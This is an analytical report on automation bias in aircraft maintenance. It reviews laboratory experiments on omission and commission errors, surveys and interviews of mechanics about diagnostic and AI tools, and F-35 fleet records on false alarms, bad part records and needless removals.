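The size of the loss on the 12 events should be treated with some caution. Students without an aid got about 82% of the ordinary events right but nearly all of the 12, although the two groups of events should have been no different for them. Scoring may be part of the reason, because for the six unprompted events Skitka counted an omission only if a student made no response, not if they pressed the wrong button. Harder events or stricter scoring might have reduced the unaided group's lead. The difference between 2.44 and 0.18 is still large, and both figures come from the same events scored in the same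 way.

The aid prompted the students for 94% of events, and about 94% of its instructions were correct, but on average the students estimated both figures at only about 82%. They still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions, so excessive faith in the aid does not fully explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table appears to show the opposite. In it, students who gave higher estimates of the share of events on which the aid had failed made fewer errors.

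The aid did not seem to free much attention for other work, either. Students with the aid were no better with the joystick than those without it, and they rated the task equally difficult.

### How good an aid has to be

If people's results follow the aid's reliability as closely as they did in Skitka's experiment, the aid helps only if it is more accurate than they are alone. Her unaided students were right about 84% of the time, so an aid that was right 80% of the time would have made them less accurate if they had followed it as closely. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled the results of 20 studies and found a lower threshold: people tended to do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. The threshold should vary with how well people can do the job alone and how readily they abandon a bad aid, so 70% is a rough average.

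The 70% test is also hard to apply to rare faults. Events happen often in most of these experiments, so an aid's overall accuracy may be close to the share of its alerts that are true. The monitor in the earlier calculation was right on 99% of flights but in only 4% of its alerts. It would pass the test on overall accuracy but fail badly on the share of true alerts, even though those alerts were well worth an inspection. A maintenance manager who rejects a vibration monitor because fewer than 70% of its alerts are true would be misusing the result.

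A single reliability figure also combines false alarms, which weaken people's compliance with alerts, and misses, which weaken their reliance on silence. The two effects are difficult to separate in service because changing the threshold changes both error rates. If mechanics respond faster after an airline changes a threshold, the airline cannot tell from its own records which error caused the difference. Wickens and Colcombe point out that experimenters can vary one error while holding the other constant. They cite work by Dixon and Wickens and by Maltz and Shinar that did so, and judge that the results tend to support the distinction between the two effects.

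### Training with deliberate failures

If people respond separately to false alerts and to silence, practice with one kind of failure may not prepare them for the other. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 participants, who supervised a simulated process while doing other tasks. An automated system raised an alarm when something failed and diagnosed the cause. During training, some participants experienced failures that the system did not detect. The others were only warned that the system might fail.

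Participants who had experienced undetected failures watched the process more closely afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they became no more careful about the diagnoses, and followed wrong ones as often as the other group did. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect on these commission errors. In related work from the same laboratory, participants who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

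For a maintenance school, this suggests that an exercise in which the computer misses a leaking valve will do little to protect a trainee from a confident diagnosis of the wrong valve. A course would need exercises on both kinds of error. In its report on digital aircraft, NLR similarly proposes that mechanics practise unexpected troubleshooting scenarios without the complete manual. It bases the proposal on a literature review and discussions with instructors and mechanics, and it did not test whether mechanics trained this way find more faults.

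A second experiment by Skitka suggests that verbal instruction also has some effect. During training, Skitka told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must. A third group received the same order to check, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

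Out of six opportunities, the first group made an average of 3.84 commission errors, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's result differed reliably from the others. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third, but people who had just heard about it still followed more than two wrong instructions in six. None of the training reduced omission errors, and the word "Verify" had no measurable effect on either kind. Adding "confirm fault before removal" to every diagnostic message would probably help an airline little, at least once mechanics have seen it a few hundred times.

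Explaining the bias reduced only commission errors, while experience of undetected failures reduced only omission errors. The tasks and participants differed, so this pattern may be a coincidence. If it is not, a course would benefit from combining explanation with practice.

Training could also go too far, as Bainbridge warned about staged failures. A mechanic who has learned to look for wrong advice may begin to reject good advice. Skitka's second experiment concentrated on omission and commission errors, so it is a poor guide to whether her trained students also became slower or less willing to follow correct instructions. Maintenance trials should count the real faults people dismiss as well as the sound parts they replace. Otherwise, a course that taught mechanics to ignore the computer altogether would appear completely successful because it eliminated commission errors.

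It would also help to know why people make these errors. Skitka distinguishes between people who act before looking for other evidence and people who see it but give it less weight than the machine's advice. A third possibility is that people look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in. If there is a corroded connector beside the suspect controller, a mandatory inspection step might help a mechanic who would otherwise not look at the connector. It would do little for one who saw the corrosion but trusted the computer's diagnosis more, and nothing for one who looked at the connector without noticing the corrosion.

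### A second person

The same experiment tested whether a colleague helps. Of Skitka's 144 students, 48 worked alone and the other 96 formed 48 crews of two. In each crew, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the display and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for noticing events.

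On average, students missed 1.85 of six unprompted events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and crews of two did not do significantly better than people working alone. The scores varied so widely that an improvement of about half an error per crew could have gone undetected. The results do rule out the large gain expected if two people searched independently. In that case, if each missed 30% of events, both would miss the same event only 9% of the time.

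The students were evidently not searching independently. They had the same screen and the same advice, and each could assume that the other was watching. Skitka connects this with social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group. She cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A related NASA simulation with crews of professional pilots also found automation bias errors, but it did not test pilots alone for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

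Aviation maintenance relies heavily on second checks, and this experiment does not show that they fail. The co-pilots had arithmetic to do, no controls of their own and no professional standard to uphold. An inspector who examines a finished repair does a different job and has time set aside for it. The result applies better to two mechanics using the same maintenance computer at the gate. If the second mechanic agrees after reading the same message as the first, the second signature may add little evidence.

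### Mechanics, inspectors and newer software

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have given licensed mechanics both right and wrong advice from a machine and then had them make a realistic decision about releasing an aircraft. In 2017, NLR observed that researchers had done many experiments on how automation affects pilots but considerably fewer on maintenance. Software that uses machine learning or language models has since come into use in hangars, but controlled evidence about how mechanics respond to its mistakes still seems to be lacking.

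Engine inspection would be a good place to start. Inspectors look inside the engine with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube, to find cracks and missing metal on the blades, and software can now mark suspected damage in the pictures. A researcher could test whether inspectors still find damage that the software leaves unmarked. The inspectors would see pictures of blades in known condition, with correct marks, wrong marks or no marks, and decide whether the engine may stay in service.

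The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where radiologists also search images for small and uncommon defects. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, accuracy fell at every level of experience, and less experienced readers were more likely to follow the suggestions. In the cockpit experiment by Mosier and colleagues, however, more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. Experts may be better at recognising bad advice but have also had more years of finding nothing wrong when the system gave no alert. Two experiments in different professions are not enough to establish this, and an airline would be unwise to assume that its senior inspectors need less protection.

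Any such trial would have to make the aid fail far more often than it would at work, because researchers would otherwise need thousands of hours to observe a few errors. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes of simulated flying, or once every five or six minutes. A mechanic may use a good diagnostic system for months before it gives a seriously wrong answer. Frequent failures may also keep people alert, so participants could seem more careful in the laboratory than they would be at work.

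Other differences have the opposite effect. The students had ten minutes of full practice, took part for course credit and could harm nobody. They had seconds to respond while also operating a joystick. A mechanic in a hangar can stop, fetch a meter, read the wiring diagram or telephone the manufacturer, and he can recognise a burnt connector by its smell. He might therefore catch a wrong diagnosis that a student would follow. Like Bainbridge's argument, the results probably apply best to the gate and the flight deck, where there is less time for such checks.

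Skitka's students knew that the gauges were never wrong, so whenever the aid contradicted the gauges, the right answer was certain. Mechanics seldom have evidence this reliable. An oil sample from a gearbox can be clean while a bearing is cracking. The students' errors show that people can neglect good evidence when a machine tells them what to do, but they do not measure how often a mechanic should overrule a vibration alert that he cannot verify.

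Manuals also make the comparison with the laboratory harder. In the laboratory, the aid and the gauges were separate sources, and the instructions gave the gauges priority. In maintenance, the computer may direct the mechanic to the manual page that fits its diagnosis, so a mechanic who follows the manual carefully can still be working on the wrong component. A second check could fail for the same reason if the inspector verifies only that the mechanic followed the page correctly. The inspector might do better to examine the system before reading the computer's diagnosis, and a trial could compare that order with the usual one, using the same people and the same faults.

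## What mechanics and instructors report

Interviews and surveys include the people most of the experiments left out. Mechanics can describe how a monitoring system has changed an ordinary shift and whether they understand its advice. They are less able to say how often they follow wrong advice, because they probably would not have followed it if they had noticed it was wrong.

### From older aircraft to digital ones

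For its study of digital aircraft, NLR interviewed 12 licensed mechanics who had worked on an older aircraft and then on a heavily automated one. Six were from the Dutch armed forces and had moved from the Lynx helicopter to the NH90. The other six were from the airline KLM and had moved mainly from the Boeing 737 to the 787. The two groups gave much the same account.

On the older aircraft, mechanics worked from paper logbooks and often removed and refitted parts. On the newer ones, the health management system often displays a suggested repair with the complaint, links it to the relevant page of the manual, and can send its findings to the ground during flight. Mechanics solve most problems on these aircraft with computer tests and resets in the cockpit. They also replace many units whole, so they felt that deep knowledge of a system mattered less than it used to.

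The older systems gave mechanics readings, while the newer ones often give a conclusion. The mechanics could not always see how a proposed repair related to the original problem, or which data the system had used. A mechanic who sees a low pressure reading can ask whether a leak, a stuck valve or a bad sensor would explain it. If the screen shows only an instruction to replace the valve, he has much less information for working out the cause.

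They still trusted the system and felt that it supported them well. Once they were used to it, they found the thinking at least as easy as before. In NLR's summary of their experience, mechanics "should never think they know better than the system" and should consult experts if the manuals offer no solution.

Those are NLR's words, not a mechanic's, and they may be partly about following procedures exactly. The mechanics explained that a computer test can fail if someone does the steps in the wrong order. In one example, the test fails because hydraulic power is already on when the mechanic reaches the step for switching it on. The mechanic then has to work out whether the steps are ordered for safety or only to suit the program. It is useful for mechanics to learn not to skip steps, but they become vulnerable to commission errors if they learn never to question a diagnosis.

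When the fault isolation manual had no answer, the mechanics tried resets, pieced information together and talked to colleagues before calling the engineering department and risking a delay. Some shared photographs in a group chat. The missing answer prompted this troubleshooting, whereas a wrong diagnosis that appears certain would not. It is unclear from the interviews how often the mechanics questioned such a diagnosis. They did know that the system was sometimes wrong, mainly when several events on the aircraft combined in a way its designers had not foreseen.

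NLR suggests that the mechanics trusted the system partly because they had rarely known it to be inaccurate. Their trust was justified if the system really was rarely inaccurate, but mechanics may not hear about all of its errors. When a new controller fails to fix a fault, the message may come back on someone else's shift. When a workshop finds nothing wrong with the old controller, the mechanic who removed it may never find out.

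Some of the changes had little to do with monitoring. Both employers had reorganised the work when the new aircraft arrived, and KLM had begun to give individual technicians both mechanical and avionics privileges. Because the aircraft were new, mechanics also had less experience to draw on and fewer spare parts.

### Lost practice and lost skill

NLR also held two workshops with 43 maintenance instructors at a training seminar in Maastricht in 2015. The instructors were far more worried than the mechanics. They feared that mechanics were losing their troubleshooting skills and their "technical feeling", gained no hands-on experience, and trusted computers without knowing what the computers were doing. One blunt comment was that mechanics get lazy. The instructors also complained that training was shrinking while aircraft became more complex.

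Before the discussion, the instructors had watched a five-minute presentation on the risks of automation described in the literature. The organisers then asked them what the risks were, and asked nothing about benefits. Their answers may therefore partly repeat what they had just heard. They also raised concerns such as hacking, high costs and lost jobs, which were not among the four risks that NLR had drawn from the literature. NLR does not report how many instructors raised each concern, so any one concern could have come from thirty instructors or from one.

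Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Human Factors in Aircraft MRO* (2025; MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul) describes a less leading exercise. Bill Johnson, a human factors specialist who teaches government inspectors and airline staff, has started each class since 2010 by asking people to write down the five biggest human factors challenges on a blank sheet. He says the lists have changed little and include staffing, time pressure, fatigue, complacency, compliance with procedures and learning new technology. He gives only examples, without counts, and does not mention troubleshooting skill. Instructors in Maastricht might have ranked troubleshooting skill lower if nobody had brought it up first.

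The 12 mechanics did not fear that their own generation was losing its knowledge, because they and their colleagues still wanted to know how things worked. They were less sure about future mechanics, who might follow the computer without questioning it. They were also unsure whether those mechanics would need to think for themselves, since that would depend on how accurate the systems became.

Nobody tested either group's claims by giving mechanics a fault to find. The mechanics were judging their own skills, and the instructors, who were judging other people's, earn their living from training. All 12 mechanics had also worked on older aircraft, where they had to find more faults themselves. If Bainbridge was right about later generations, these mechanics would be among the last to lose the skill. Their confidence is therefore equally compatible with her argument and with there being no problem.

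Mechanics' reports that they get less practice are more reliable than what mechanics or instructors say about lost skill, because people can report what they do all day more accurately than they can judge how well they would do something they rarely attempt. If most jobs end with a reset, mechanics are getting less practice at tracing faults. That doesn't show how much skill they lose as a result, and research on how fast troubleshooting skill fades is mixed.

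A researcher could measure the loss of skill by asking mechanics to trace a set of faults with a wiring diagram and a meter, then testing them again after several years on digital aircraft. Comparing 737 mechanics with 787 mechanics on a single day would be quicker, but misleading if the airline had picked its best people for the 787. NLR found no validated data on failures caused by automation in maintenance and recommended long-term research to collect some.

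### A survey about artificial intelligence

Miller and colleagues asked about newer and more varied software. Their online survey ran from June 2025 to February 2026 and received 102 complete responses. Only 36% of the respondents were maintenance technicians, while 33% were managers and 30% were "other". The researchers do not explain how they recruited people, and they do not separate the answers by job.

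They report that 72% of respondents believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but that only 37% trust it to assist with maintenance and 70% do not trust it to make decisions. It would be odd for so many people to think AI accurate and so few to trust it. The contradiction largely disappears when the middle answers are counted separately:

| Question | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable | Headline |
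|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with maintenance | 37% | 42% | 21% | 37% trust it |
| Confident that AI decides accurately and in time | 21% | 52% | 28% | 72% believe it can |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 28% | 38% | 34% | 67% believe it is |
| Would trust AI to decide without them | 29% | 34% | 36% | 70% do not |
| Would trust AI's decision as much as a person's | 23% | 34% | 43% | 23% would |

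Miller and colleagues counted the middle answer as belief in AI on the two questions about confidence, where it was "somewhat" confident, and as distrust on the question about letting AI decide alone, where it was "neutral". The 72% is not wrong, because someone who is somewhat confident does have a mildly favourable opinion. But only 21% were very or extremely confident that AI makes accurate and timely decisions, and only 36% disagreed that they would trust it to decide alone.

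About 80% of respondents thought it very or extremely important to understand how AI systems make decisions, and another 15% thought it somewhat important. (The paper gives the total as 96%, but its table adds up to 95%.) Being able to override the system and stay informed was very or extremely important to 89%. Because that question combined the two, some of the 89% may have cared only about staying informed.

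The totals also imply that at least 19 of the 102 people both considered the override very or extremely important and said they would trust AI to decide without them. These answers can be consistent, since someone may want a veto for emergencies and expect hardly ever to use it. A strong wish to be able to override a system is therefore a poor guide to how often a person would check its decisions. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, a Dutch study based on a literature review and interviews with experts in several fields, likewise lists control over the decision among the factors that help people accept predictive maintenance, but accepting a system is different from checking its decisions.

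The survey by Miller and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that the industry needs maintainers to trust AI more, because it did not measure how accurate the systems were. They asked about AI in general, after giving examples that ranged from engine diagnosis to work planning, so "neutral" may have been a sensible answer.

### Reluctance to act on a prediction

Attitudes may also depend on what the software is for. *Predictive Data Analytics in Aviation Maintenance* (Wilson, Mrusek and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot survey, from the same university, of 28 maintenance students in the United States and Singapore, most of them with military experience. The students were more confident about using predictive tools for troubleshooting than for scheduling repairs, which could mean delaying a routine repair on the software's advice. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was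 too small for statistical conclusions, but the preference would be reasonable. A mechanic who is troubleshooting is already looking at the aircraft, whereas postponing a repair may mean that nobody looks at the part for months.

In GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the US Congress's auditors, officials from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps said that some maintainers doubted the predictions. They said overworked staff hesitated to repair something that was not yet broken, or to change a routine maintenance interval without knowing why. These are officials' accounts of what maintainers think, and officials promoting a programme may blame resistance on culture when the software is at fault.

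In a first demonstration of predictive maintenance aboard a Navy ship, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were incorrect. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who acted on more of the prompts in a second demonstration. Because the Navy made both changes together, it is impossible to tell how much each one helped. But the crew's scepticism was at least partly justified, and coaching alone might have persuaded them to act on bad advice.

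Maintainers may also believe a prediction but be unable to act on it. GAO describes KC-135 tanker components that the Air Force chose for predictive maintenance because it had enough spares, but three years later it had none left. Military units also normally have to hand in a broken part before they receive a new one, which is awkward when the old part still works, although the Air Force and Navy arranged exceptions for trials. A manager who saw only that mechanics had not acted on a prediction could easily mistake a shortage of parts for distrust.

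European research on condition-based maintenance (CBM) has also raised the question of trust, but with less input from mechanics. The EU project ReMAP produced a report on the subject, *Hazards and Safety Barriers related with CBM technologies* (Bieber, Lee and Mitici, 2020), with contributions from KLM and the aircraft maker Embraer. *Analyzing Emerging Challenges for Data-Driven Predictive Aircraft Maintenance* (Lee, Mitici and colleagues, 2023) describes a brainstorming session in which ten experts suggested what might go wrong. Analysts sorted the ideas into 20 hazards, and the researchers named building trust in the technology as one of three main challenges, along with reliable algorithms and good communication.

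No mechanics took part in the session. The staff who decide which maintenance tasks an aircraft needs spoke for them, because the researchers expected the mechanics' role to change very little. The mechanics NLR interviewed, half of whom worked for KLM, had already described considerable changes to their work. A planner may see the same kind of work order as before, while the mechanic who receives it can no longer tell why the system recommends replacing the part.

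Few other studies since 2023 seem to have asked maintainers about automated diagnosis. In *Human Factors Considerations for Critical Maintenance Tasks*, Aherne, Hunt and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts about a related subject, the transition to digital maintenance documents.

### Doubting advice and checking it

A mechanic who says he distrusts a system may still follow its recommendations, much as pilots in the fire-warning experiment shut down an engine on evidence they later called insufficient. Time pressure and the risk of blame give him more reason to comply.

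Doubt can also lead people to ignore an alert altogether, in which case they check it no more than if they had obeyed it. A mechanic who dismisses every vibration alert and one who investigates each of them might both tick "disagree" on a questionnaire that asks whether they trust the system. A third might tick "agree" and still measure the voltage at the connector before replacing anything, because he was taught to work that way.

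To find out who checks, a researcher would have to track each piece of advice and record whether the mechanic tested the part before removing it, what the test showed, and whether the advice was right. The researcher could then compare those records with the same mechanics' survey answers to see whether those who doubted the advice checked more. Even tracking the advice would be difficult in the US armed forces. The DoD Inspector General (2022), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that the forces had no standard way to distinguish parts that maintainers removed because of a forecast from parts they removed for other reasons.

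## Fleet records of needless maintenance

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Fleet records list alerts, removed parts and hours on the ground, and they cover far more flights than a researcher could watch. Most operators keep these records private, but Congress's auditors and the Pentagon's test office have reported on the F-35 fighter's maintenance software for more than a decade.

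The F-35's designers wanted to get rid of needless maintenance. PHM Society's *Prognostics and Health Management* (2009), a presentation on the aircraft's health monitoring, says the aims included eliminating false alarms, "cannot duplicate" events (a mechanic cannot reproduce a reported fault) and "retest OK" events (a removed part passes its workshop test).

In flight, the aircraft's diagnostics generate a health reporting code for each suspected fault. On the ground, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) processes these codes, orders parts, schedules maintenance and stores records for many individual parts. Critics have blamed ALIS for two largely unrelated errors. Sometimes the aircraft's diagnostics report a fault in a sound part. At other times they find no fault, but ALIS shows the aircraft as grounded because a part's electronic record is wrong or missing. Better sensors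 might reduce the false fault reports but would not correct the records.

### False fault reports

The F-35's requirements allowed one false alarm per 50 flight hours. In May 2014, Pentagon testers recorded one every 0.23 hours, or about every 14 minutes, more than 200 times the permitted rate.

| Measure of the diagnostics | Requirement | May 2013 | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-critical failures they were able to detect | 98% | 74% | 81% |
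| Detectable failures they detected correctly | 98% | 73% | 81% |
| Electronic faults traced to one component | 90% | 77% | 72% |
| Other faults traced to one component | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Other faults traced to three components or fewer | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Flight hours per false alarm | 50 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Flight hours per false alarm critical to flight safety | 450 | 69 | 170 |

The comparison is a little harsh, because the requirement applied to a mature fleet with 200,000 flight hours and the F-35 had flown only about a tenth of that. But over the year, false alarms became more than twice as frequent, while the diagnostics detected more of the real failures. Lower alert thresholds would have had both effects, although new software could have caused them in other ways.

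False alarms critical to flight safety became less frequent over the same year. By May 2014 they made up only about one in 740 of all false alarms. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often a pilot had reason to worry, though a better one of mechanics' work after landing. A flight of an hour and a half would have produced six or seven false alarms on average.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*, Representative Michael Turner told a congressional hearing in 2015 that he and his colleagues had learned of an 80% false-positive rate on a visit to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Turner chaired the House panel that oversees tactical aircraft. He was recounting a conversation with maintainers, and the figure came without a definition or a count. Sean Stackley, the Navy's head of acquisition, did not dispute it at the hearing and called false positives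 a "very real concern".

A rough check suggests that the figure was plausible if it meant the share of alerts that were false. In mid-2014 the F-35 needed unscheduled maintenance about once per flight hour and had a little over four false alarms per flight hour. If every maintenance job had begun with one correct alert, about 80% of all alerts would have been false. The true share could be higher, because many jobs, such as changing worn tyres, would have begun without an alert, or lower, because one real fault can set off several codes.

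Alerts that are right one time in five can still be worth investigating, but F-35 squadrons received a great many such alerts. Pentagon testers found that maintainers were running additional built-in tests and relying on contractors to work out which faults were real. They were also carrying out extra scheduled inspections, which health monitoring is supposed to reduce. These measures helped with troubleshooting, but they increased the labour needed for each flight hour and reduced the number of flights.

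Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, blamed old software. According to AIN (2015), the company said that its Block 2B software had reduced false positives by 50% compared with earlier versions, and that the aircraft at Eglin were still using those versions. It expected false codes to become "negligible" with later software. Even half the rate of May 2014 would have meant about two false alarms per flight hour. Lockheed Martin also described steady improvement from each version to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the worsening that testers measured between 2013 and 2014, unless the company was counting something different.

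### Filtering out known false alarms

Engineers can reduce false alarms by correcting the diagnostics on the aircraft, but it is quicker to filter out false codes before mechanics see them. Engineers keep a list of codes they know to be false, and the ground software hides any code from the flight that is on the list. An ALIS update in early 2014 reduced the number of nuisance codes that maintainers saw, although they still had to match some codes by hand between different parts of the system.

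A filter can only suppress a false alarm that somebody has already investigated. A mechanic has to check the part and find it sound, probably several times and on several aircraft, before an engineer can be confident that the code is false. The engineer must also work out when it is false. A low-pressure code might be meaningless while a pump is starting but important ten minutes later, so a filter that always hid it would hide real faults too. It is therefore safer to add codes to the filter slowly.

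New aircraft software can undo some of this work. Changing the timing of a test or the limits for a reading may cause new false alarms. It may also give an old code a new meaning, so that engineers have to check whether the code still belongs on the list. The F-35 programme planned to release new software every six months from 2018. By September 2019 the 430 aircraft delivered to the United States and other countries were using six versions, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Engineers may need a separate list for each version, and the next version may be due by the time they have a good list.

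Supervisors could avoid the delay by cancelling a code without opening a work order if they recognised it as a false alarm that was not yet on the list. Pentagon testers pointed out in the mid-2010s that this saved time but distorted the statistics. The programme counted a false alarm only when a maintainer signed off a work order noting that the reported fault had not occurred, so it left out the cancelled codes.

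The recorded count of false alarms left out cancelled codes, which are clear cases of a person overruling the machine. If the count fell, the cause might be better diagnostics, but it might equally be a longer filter list or supervisors cancelling codes more readily. It was also impossible to tell from the count how often supervisors had cancelled codes that were correct.

### Sound aircraft with bad records

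Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining hours of life. Under F-35 policy, ALIS must hold the record of every such part on an aircraft before the aircraft can fly. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground.

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that this sometimes grounded aircraft that were ready to fly. GAO's staff visited five of the ten American F-35 bases, chosen to include each service that flies the aircraft. Maurer, the GAO director responsible for the work, told Congress in *F-35 Sustainment* (2020) that users at all five bases had the problem frequently. The users said that maintainers often knew the parts were correctly installed and safe.

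People at one base reported "between zero and 400 issues per week" with records during six months of 2019, according to GAO's report, as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Reports of this figure often omit the lower end of the range. The 400 was for the worst week at one base, and it cannot be turned into a rate without the number of aircraft there. The agreement among the five bases is better evidence that the problem was widespread.

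A mechanic cannot check these alerts in the same way as a false fault report. He can see that the right part is in the right place and works, but not how many hours of life a turbine component has left, because a part near its limit may look new. He may know for certain that the aircraft is sound if the missing record concerns only a part number, but if it concerns remaining life, he is relying on some other record, and ALIS has correctly reported that something is missing.

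Users at all five bases kept their own records outside ALIS because they did not always trust its data. At one base they estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the full-time work of three to six people. This labour would not appear in any count of false alarms or needless removals, because nobody had flagged a sound part as faulty or replaced one. It was also a new source of error, since users at one base told GAO that they might overlook something critical when they tracked an aircraft's status by hand in spreadsheets.

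### Flying when ALIS signalled not to

When maintainers thought ALIS was wrong, they could try to correct the record, which often meant asking the contractor for help. Otherwise the decision went to squadron leaders, or to staff designated by the maintenance squadron's commander, who could accept the risk and let the aircraft fly. The users who reported the 400 problems a week said that their leaders commonly did so for aircraft with more than 20 bad records.

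Maurer found that the practice varied by base and type of part. One commander generally required maintainers to resolve the data problems before he released an aircraft, but he said his squadron would fly anyway in wartime. His position is reasonable if he thinks the bad records carry a small but real risk, worth taking for a combat mission but not for a training flight. It would make less sense if he were sure the alerts were meaningless, because he would then be grounding aircraft needlessly in peacetime.

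When Pentagon testers tried a new version of the ALIS software in 2014, they found that its manual override still did not work correctly, a critical deficiency they had already reported in the previous version. As a result, ALIS could keep showing an aircraft as unable to perform its missions even after someone tried to overrule it, and people higher up who looked only at ALIS would have thought the aircraft was broken.

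F-35 crews and maintainers evidently still used their own judgement in these cases, because they disagreed with the system and acted on that. But some told GAO they worried that squadrons which continually ignored alerts caused by bad data might one day ignore an alert about a real fault, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. GAO reported this as a danger and did not say that the habit of ignoring alerts had already led to a missed fault.

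Two bases had tried to measure the flying time lost to the false groundings. At one, problems with ALIS kept aircraft on the ground for 16,221 hours in the year to September 2019, which was 2% of the possible hours. The other reported 3,264 hours in the 2018 fiscal year, or 0.5%. Spread evenly, these losses come to about a week per aircraft per year at the first base and about two days at the second.

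The losses were smaller than one might expect from the complaints, but the counts were incomplete. They covered only aircraft that stayed on the ground, and left out the hours people spent on workarounds and the times a leader decided to fly anyway. If the data were equally bad at two bases, the one whose commander readily overruled ALIS would have lost fewer hours than the one whose commander insisted on correcting the records. The difference between 2% and 0.5% could therefore be due to the commanders as much as the software.

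The missing decisions could have been the most useful part of the record. After a leader allowed a flight, maintainers presumably corrected or replaced the bad records eventually, and they would then have known whether the part had been within its limits. A squadron that kept a list of those outcomes could work out how often its leaders had been right, both overall and for each type of part. That would help it decide which alerts justify grounding an aircraft for a day.

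### From ALIS to ODIN

In January 2020, the Pentagon began to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The programme hoped ODIN could be fully operational by December 2022. Inside Defense (2022) reported that a dozen sites in the United States and Europe had received new ODIN servers by January 2022, but that it was unclear when the software would follow.

Two years later, DOT&E (2024) found that squadrons were running the old ALIS software on the new ODIN hardware. Maintainers said that this was faster, which relieved some of the delays they had complained about. But many of the old software problems remained, and DOT&E was still urging the programme to reduce inconsistent, inaccurate and missing data on everything from aircraft configuration to the remaining life of components.

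The move from ALIS to ODIN was still going on in 2026. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026) reported a $47.6 million order to the company for work that included the move. In a 2026 update to its earlier findings, GAO writes in one place that ALIS has been renamed ODIN and in another that it will be renamed when the upgrade is complete, so the name of a squadron's system doesn't show which software it runs.

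The Pentagon has made more progress in measuring the problem. In 2014 GAO recommended that it define how well ALIS should perform, but in 2020 GAO found that testers were still only checking whether each version was better than the last, for example by timing how long screens took to load. In April 2026 the Pentagon showed GAO that it now had targets for ODIN, including for how quickly people can complete certain maintenance tasks, and a process for measuring its effect on the fleet. GAO accepted that this met its recommendations. However, a target for speed would not show how often ODIN grounds a sound aircraft, and as of October 2026 no published figure appears to show whether bad records have become less common since 2019.

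The fleet's overall availability cannot fill that gap. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in the 2021 fiscal year to 44% in 2025. The programme office's review listed six causes of the fall, including too few spare parts, limited repair capacity and corrosion, but not the diagnostics or ALIS. Air Force officials partly blamed software for the fall in 2025, but they meant delays to the aircraft's own software, which had led the programme to accept new aircraft that could not yet perform missions.

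ALIS may have contributed without appearing on the list, since for most of that period the Pentagon had no process for measuring its effect. One of the listed causes kept aircraft on the ground needlessly but involved no alert. Maintainers were carrying out several inspections separately when they could have done them together.

### Parts that pass the workshop test

The most common measure of needless maintenance is the number of removals that end in "no fault found", because workshops test nearly every expensive unit they receive and keep the results.

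As DOT&E explains, removals include worn parts, such as tyres, as well as parts that later turn out not to have failed, and the F-35's published figures do not separate the two. In the 2014 data, maintainers removed a part from an F-35A about every three flight hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Struggled With Reliability, Maintainability, Availability in 2023* gives the F-35A's result for that year as 108% of the requirement, or about one removal every seven hours. This is a large improvement, but longer-lasting tyres would have improved the figure even if mechanics had removed just as many working computers.

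A percentage can mislead if it is unclear what it is a percentage of. Suppose an airline removes 1,000 units in a year, 300 because they are worn or have reached a fixed life limit and 700 because mechanics suspect a fault. If 280 of the 700 pass their test, the rate is 40% of suspected faults but only 28% of all removals. An airline that switched from the first calculation to the second could report a large improvement without changing its maintenance.

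Trade articles often say that around half of the electronic units removed from aircraft pass their workshop test, and that these removals cost the US armed forces $2 billion a year or more. These figures have circulated for years, usually without the data or method behind them. They are good evidence that people in the industry think the problem is large, but they are too vague to show whether it has grown or shrunk as monitoring has spread, or to compare fleets.

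The cost of needless removals is hard to estimate because labour is only part of it. Sending a sound unit to the workshop also leaves the fleet with one fewer spare until it returns. An operator that sends ten units of one type to the workshop each month, and waits three months for each, has 30 away at any time. If 40% of them are sound, the operator has to own 12 extra units to cover the needless removals. For a fleet already short of spares, like the F-35's, this could matter more than the mechanics' time, because each sound unit also delays the repair of broken ones behind it in the queue.

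Some working components will reach the workshop even if the diagnostics meet their specification. The F-35's diagnostics were required to trace 90% of non-electronic faults to three or fewer components. If only one of three is faulty and a mechanic replaces them all to make sure the aircraft can depart, the other two will pass their tests in the workshop. The mechanic could avoid this by replacing them one at a time and testing the aircraft after each, but that might take all night. The workshop would record two needless removals, even though replacing all three may have helped the squadron get the aircraft repaired on time.

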